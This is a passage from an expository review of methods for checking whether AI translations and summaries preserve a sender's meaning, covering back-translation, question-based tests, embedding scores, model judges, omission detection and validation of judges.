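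The sample deliberately included many risky translations, so the percentages don't predict what a reader would find in ordinary use. The ranking of the methods is more informative. When a stronger model is available, having it compare the original with the translation directly seems to work better than translating back and measuring the loss. Back-translation still has the advantage that a sender who doesn't know the target language can read the result and judge for themselves.

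### Which feedback helps senders decide

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested how well senders use this kind of information. They showed 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish a series of 20 sentences about COVID-19 and their Spanish translations. Half of the translations were good enough to share and half needed a bilingual person to check them, according to a majority of five bilingual annotators. The participants decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They then saw one of four kinds of feedback and decided again.

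| Feedback | Correct decisions | Right decision changed to wrong | Wrong decision left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Explanation written by an AI | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Participants made significantly better decisions than their first ones after seeing any kind of feedback except the highlights. The highlights marked words in the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read. AskQE's question table led to significantly better decisions than the explanations or the highlights, but its lead over back-translation could be due to chance.

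AI explanations led people to abandon correct decisions more often than any other feedback did. Yet participants rated explanations, back-translations and question tables equally helpful, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 each. A company that chose its feedback from user ratings alone could easily pick the wrong kind. The explanations came from Llama 3 70B, and a stronger model might write more reliable ones.

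Only about 18 participants saw each kind of feedback, and the question-table group was ahead of the highlights group on a measure combining accuracy with confidence before either saw any feedback. The sentences also came from the collection that Ki and colleagues had used to develop AskQE, which may have given the question table an advantage.

Participants were generally better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones. Catching bad ones matters more for a sender, because approving one can mislead the recipient without either person knowing, while sending a good translation for an unnecessary check wastes some time.

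### Errors that slip through

Errors can cancel out in back-translation. Suppose the AI translates the engineer's "seal" as *foca*, the Spanish word for the animal. *Foca* translates back as "seal", so the back-translation matches the original, and a question about the suspected cause gets the answer "the seal" from both. But the manager reads that the suspected cause is an animal. Laban and colleagues argue that errors rarely cancel because models make them at random, but this one isn't random. Like the relay that always reverses the answer, it can be undone perfectly and still mislead the recipient. Using a different translator for the back-translation wouldn't help, because "seal" is a correct translation of *foca*.

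The back-translation can also introduce errors. A good Spanish word for this kind of seal is *junta*, which can also mean a board or committee, so a correct translation might come back as "I suspect the board", and the engineer would reject it. A second back-translation from another system could help, since the two systems are less likely to choose the same wrong meaning. Likewise, a low score in DELEGATE-52 doesn't show whether the model made its mistake on the way out or on the way back.

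A question test also can't find an error that nobody asks about. Without the sixth question in the shipment example, the score would be 100%. Additions are especially likely to be missed, because AskQE takes its questions from the original. In one of Ki and colleagues' comparisons, translations with a harmful addition scored 0.809 on average, almost the same as those with a harmless synonym (0.816). Translations with an alteration scored 0.475. AskQE also has trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "fever" becoming "high fever", so it might miss a mild preference becoming a firm one.

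An evaluator can catch more additions by also writing questions from the delivered text and answering them from the original. If the Spanish version adds an instruction to notify the client, the question "Whom should the manager notify?" has no answer in the engineer's message. The same two-way test works on summaries, and it needs no back-translation if the summary is in the same language as the message. The manager's email service has both the message and the summary, so it could run the test before showing the summary to anyone.

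The sender can name the points that matter most, and the AI can ask the recipient a question about each. Ki and colleagues liken their approach to teach-back, in which a doctor asks a patient to explain the instructions in their own words. An AI intermediary could ask the manager to explain, in Spanish, what to do if the client objects, and then show the engineer the reply. Translating the reply could introduce new errors, but it would still show what the manager had understood. The exchange would also give a manager who had read about a *foca* a chance to ask what it meant.

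## How far people and models can judge fidelity

Round trips and question tests produce two texts or two sets of answers, and a scorer must then decide whether they match. The scorer can be an embedding model, a model judge, an outside expert, the sender or the recipient, but each lacks something needed for that judgment.

| Scorer | What it has | What it lacks | Likely mistake with the shipment message |
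|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The two texts | A way to tell which differences matter | Gives a high score after "unless" becomes "if" |
| Model judge | The two texts and some instructions | The intention, and what the manager understood | Passes a summary that leaves out the exception |
| Outside expert | The two texts and knowledge of the subject | The same two things, and often the time to check every sentence | Approves a summary because most of it is right |
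| Sender | The intention | A view of the text as a stranger would read it | Doesn't notice that "until Thursday" is ambiguous |
| Recipient | Their own understanding | What the sender meant | Trusts a fluent text that has lost the doubt |

A recipient's rating alone mostly measures how convincing the text is. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, readers found some authors more credible after their text was relayed.

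### Asking both people the same questions

A paired test combines what the sender and the receiver know. *Quantification and Validation for Degree of Understanding in M2M Semantic Communications* (2024) proposes one for single sentences. The sender and the receiver each paraphrase the sentence several times under different constraints, and the evaluator compares their versions. A receiver who has understood the sentence should keep producing versions close to the sender's. But comparing paraphrases requires a measure of similarity, so the original problem of measuring fidelity remains.

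Short answers are easier to compare. The engineer answers questions about what the manager should conclude or do in several situations. The manager reads the AI's version and answers the same questions without seeing the engineer's answers. For example, the manager might read, "Three of 40 units failed because of a faulty seal. Please hold the shipment until Thursday."

| Question | Engineer | Manager |
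|---|---|---|
| The client says nothing. Can the goods leave on Wednesday? | No | No |
| The client objects to the delay. Can they leave on Wednesday? | Yes | No |
| Should someone order new seals today? | No | Yes |
| Has anyone arranged the hold yet? | No | No |

Two of the four answers match. The questions describe situations instead of asking what the message said, so the manager can't answer by copying a phrase.

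Raw agreement has two faults as a score. The manager may guess some answers correctly, and may get others wrong because the engineer's own words were unclear. Two comparison groups deal with this. One group answers without any message, and another reads exactly what the engineer said or wrote. If N, O and A are the average numbers of matching answers with no message, the original message and the AI's version, then

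share of the benefit kept = (A − N) / (O − N)

Suppose readers answer 20 questions and average 8 correct without the message, 18 with the original and 14 with the AI's version. The AI has then kept 6/10, or 60%, of what the original would have conveyed. A result above 100% would mean that the AI explained the message better than the sender did. Each version needs different readers, because people would remember a version they had already read. The test is therefore too slow for everyday use, but it is a good way to check whether a faster scoring method works.

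### Similarity scores miss small words and numbers

Embedding models can score sentences with opposite meanings as similar. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three models gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. A negation can be even harder to detect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Negating the sentence gave a similarity of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for a harmless change to "may very well be available".

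One reason is that researchers usually define similarity mainly by topic, and a sentence and its negation share their topic, subject and predicate (*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*, 2025).

Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 0.54 on a test of numerical details where guessing would score 0.5. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, similarity between numbers depended more on how the numbers were written than on their values. Such a model might rate "40 failures" as more similar to "400 failures" than to "39 failures".

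Laban and colleagues checked whether general-purpose scorers could replace the document parsers they had written for DELEGATE-52. They used Spearman's correlation to compare each scorer's results with the parser's on 9,851 reconstructed documents, spread across the 52 domains and the full range of scores. The correlation is 1 when two scorers rank the documents identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

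GPT-5.4, which rated each pair of documents from 0 to 100, did best, at 0.634. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from 2004, scored almost as high, at 0.624. Many of these cases were easy to judge because a document that has lost half its length is obviously damaged. Among the roughly 4,600 documents within 20% of the original length, GPT-5.4 fell to 0.474 and simple measures of text overlap fell to about 0.40. BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, scored only 0.284, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens of a text.

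Laban and colleagues state that generic measures explain less than 25% of the variance, based on squaring 0.474 to get 0.22. This limit applies only to the harder documents; across the whole sample, GPT-5.4's scores explain 40%.

Text-overlap measures marked documents down for harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges gave high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The overly generous scorers are the greater danger because an AI intermediary produces fluent text. The comparison treats the parsers as correct, but their designers chose the weights, such as 40% for a recipe's ingredients. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how much a change matters rather than what changed.

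### Model judges and the errors they catch

Judges do better when the task is only to decide whether a summary contains unsupported claims. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested judges on this task using four collections of human-labelled summaries. The best judge, GPT-4o, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, where guessing scores 50%.

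On the hardest collection, from *FaithBench* (2024), the best model judge, o3-mini, scored 68.8%. *FaithBench* deliberately uses summaries that automatic detectors disagree about, so this score understates how well judges do on ordinary summaries. Tamber and colleagues raised o3-mini's score to 84% by showing it nine other summaries of the same article with people's comments on their errors. It then caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries and passed 176 of 203 sound ones. Letting several models vote gave about 80%, less than the 84% o3-mini achieved alone. Annotated examples like these don't exist for a private email, though a company that sends similar notices every week could build up something comparable.

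A single accuracy figure also combines errors that judges find easily with errors they rarely notice. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to mark ten kinds of error in AI summaries of 192 conversations, then asked judges to find one kind at a time. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy for seven of the ten kinds.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
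|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a whole turn of the conversation | 83% | 60% |
| States a speaker's claim as a fact | 78% | 57% |
| Adds an outside explanation | 73% | 73% |
| Credits the wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Connects the wrong items | 69% | 54% |
| Adds something nobody said | 63% | 65% |
| Changes the meaning of what someone said | 55% | 52% |

Both judges performed close to chance on changed meaning, which includes exaggeration and turning a question into a statement. These changes are similar to an AI presenting the engineer's suspicion as a finding or a request as a report. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that their annotators were stricter than the models about what counts as a change. If so, the low score partly reflects different standards, and clearer instructions might raise the score.

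### Why judges overlook what is missing

GPT-5's 83% on missing turns seems to conflict with the finding that judges have trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues measured that trouble with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pairing a sound note with a copy in which one fact had been removed, added or altered. They tried eight versions of a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, varying what it checked, how it answered and how often they asked it.

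Given both notes, the eight versions of the judge scored the copy with an added or altered fact below the sound note 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so 50–63% of the time. The results were worse when the judge saw only one note, as it would in practice. The best version that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, the judge flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones.

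Fox and colleagues think models miss omissions because the question "Is anything missing?" gives them no text to check. They therefore had models list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A cheaper version that did everything in one call caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. If 15% of notes had omissions, as in their audit of commercial scribes, about half the notes this version flagged would be sound.

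GPT-5 may have succeeded for the same reason. Ramnath and colleagues asked it about each turn of the conversation separately, so it always had something specific to look for. But GPT-5 could also reason before answering, which Fox and colleagues' eight versions could not, and a missing turn is easier to spot than a missing detail. For the shipment, an evaluator should ask "Does the summary say what happens if the client objects?" rather than "Is the summary complete?"

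Omissions are also hard for models to detect outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original and a shortened version side by side and asked what was missing. Fox and colleagues report that performance was on average 56.9% lower than on a matching test with inserted text. People seem to miss omissions about as often as other errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of each. Fox and colleagues have an interest in the subject because their company runs its own judge, but they included that judge in the tests and it scored only 52% on the omission pairs.

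Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by editing the source. They replace one fact with a plausible alternative, such as "three quarters" with "two thirds", and measure how much less probable a language model then finds the summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | edited source)

Here ℓ is the average log probability per token. A summary that contains the fact should become much less probable, and one that omits it should hardly change. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method distinguished summaries with omissions from complete ones with scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Eight other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.64. Harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, the method's scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, so it had partly been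 detecting wording.

### Experts who approve mostly correct summaries

An outside expert may not be a reliable standard for checking a model judge, because the people who label summaries don't always apply the usual definition, under which one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models mark every sentence in four collections where people had given one verdict per summary. They then combined the marks using a strict rule, which took the lowest mark so that one bad sentence failed the summary, and a lenient rule, which took the average.

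The average matched people's verdicts better for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the others. In one collection, all five models found an unsupported sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, compared with between 2% and 14% in the other three. A reviewer rechecked 78 of these sentences and agreed that 61 were unsupported.

Suppose a relayed message has five correct sentences and a sixth that falsely says a hold on the goods is already in place. An expert who gives one overall verdict may approve the message, even though the false sentence could let the goods leave. A judge that accepts the message can therefore agree with people more often than a judge that rejects it. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the expert about each content unit and combining the answers by a rule chosen beforehand.

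### What people thought of summaries of their views

When an AI condenses messages from many senders, judging fidelity also means checking whose messages it preserved. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studied this with ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and compulsory vaccination. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of groups of these opinions.

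Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and rated from 1 to 5 how far the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and neutral it was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with a second summary. The summaries drew on the first group's opinions, not the raters', so the study only came close to having senders score their own messages. A low rating could mean that the AI had dropped the rater's view or that nobody in the first group had expressed it.

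General-purpose models predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations never exceeding 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the judgments and tested it on the other 900. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of how well a summary reflected their view was 0.47. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation fell to 0.20. A judge trained on one company's messages might similarly lose accuracy on another's.

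DeliberationJudge then scored 18 models, which summarised between 10 and 300 of the original opinions at a time. GPT-5 Mini came first with 0.622 out of 1, followed by GPT-5 with 0.617, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. Converted back to the five-point scale (rating = 8 × score − 1), these scores are about 4.0, 3.9 and 3.4. Scores rose with the number of opinions summarised, up to about 100, then levelled off.

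When two models rank next to each other, their order is little evidence of which is better. The published margins of error, about 0.005, leave out any error in the judge's scores. People had also rated five of the models on how well they represented the rater's view, and the judge's ranking of those five had a correlation of 0.60 with the people's ranking. A random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.60 about one time in six.

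To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model was worse at representing the participants who said yes than those who didn't. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on AI.

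The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help by restarting conversations about race. These scored 0.03 lower than the others on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002. The unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10% with those of people who felt they were in a minority. Those people often held common views but expressed them with doubt, which AI summaries tend to lose anyway.

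These gaps are in scores given by DeliberationJudge, not by the people concerned. A judge trained mostly on common opinions might give unusual ones low scores even when the summary includes them. Comparing against the random groups doesn't rule that out, because their opinions weren't unusual. A better test would be to have the minority participants rate the summaries themselves.

With 500 or 1,000 opinions, an opinion's place in the input list had no consistent effect on how well GPT-5 Mini or Qwen3-30B represented it. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but the test results in the appendix don't support this.

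An overall average can hide the people a summary leaves out. If 100 of 1,000 senders score 0.08 lower than everyone else, the average falls by only 0.008, the same as the difference between the first and fourth models in the ranking. Suppose an AI condenses reports from 100 engineers, who each rate the result out of 5. The average is 3.85 if 95 engineers give it 4 and five give it 1, but it is also 3.85 if 85 give it 4 and 15 give it 3, in which case nobody feels ignored. An evaluator should report how many senders gave the lowest ratings and check whether they have something in common.

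### Validating a judge before relying on it

Validation should start by checking whether people agree with each other, since a judge can't meaningfully match a standard that people don't share. At least two people should mark the same messages, unit by unit, without seeing each other's answers. In the deliberation study, only one person marked each item, so we can't tell how close the correlation of 0.47 is to the level of agreement between people. Written rules can help where markers disagree. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the seriousness of each omission without a rubric, their agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a rubric and a different pair of models, it was 0.66. An independent clinician who applied the same rubric to 12 findings matched the existing grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

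The next step is to compare the judge with these people on messages it hasn't seen, including messages on new topics. The report should give the detection and false-alarm rates separately. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some model judges consistently report too many errors and others too few, so error rates from different judges aren't comparable without this check.

Planting errors lets the evaluator know the right answer in advance, but omissions are hard to plant. Nearly a third of the facts in Fox and colleagues' notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed their checks, usually because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The evaluator should also plant harmless changes. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) does this by paraphrasing and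 simplifying summaries while keeping their facts, to see whether the scores change when they shouldn't.

Results then need a separate rate for each type of error. For the shipment message, the types are missing conditions, lost expressions of doubt, wrong numbers, requests turned into reports, and invented instructions.

A weak judge with known error rates can still be useful for estimating how common an error is:

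true share ≈ (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the cheaper of Fox and colleagues' two methods flagged 10% of notes, the estimate would be (10 − 6.2) / (36.9 − 6.2), or about 12%. With their best ordinary judge, the denominator would be only 1.8 percentage points, so a tiny error in either rate would make the estimate meaningless.

The formula also assumes that the judge behaves on real messages as it did in the test. Fox and colleagues found that thresholds they had set using planted errors didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes. People therefore need to keep marking a random sample of real messages, including some the judge has passed, because the omissions it missed will be in those.
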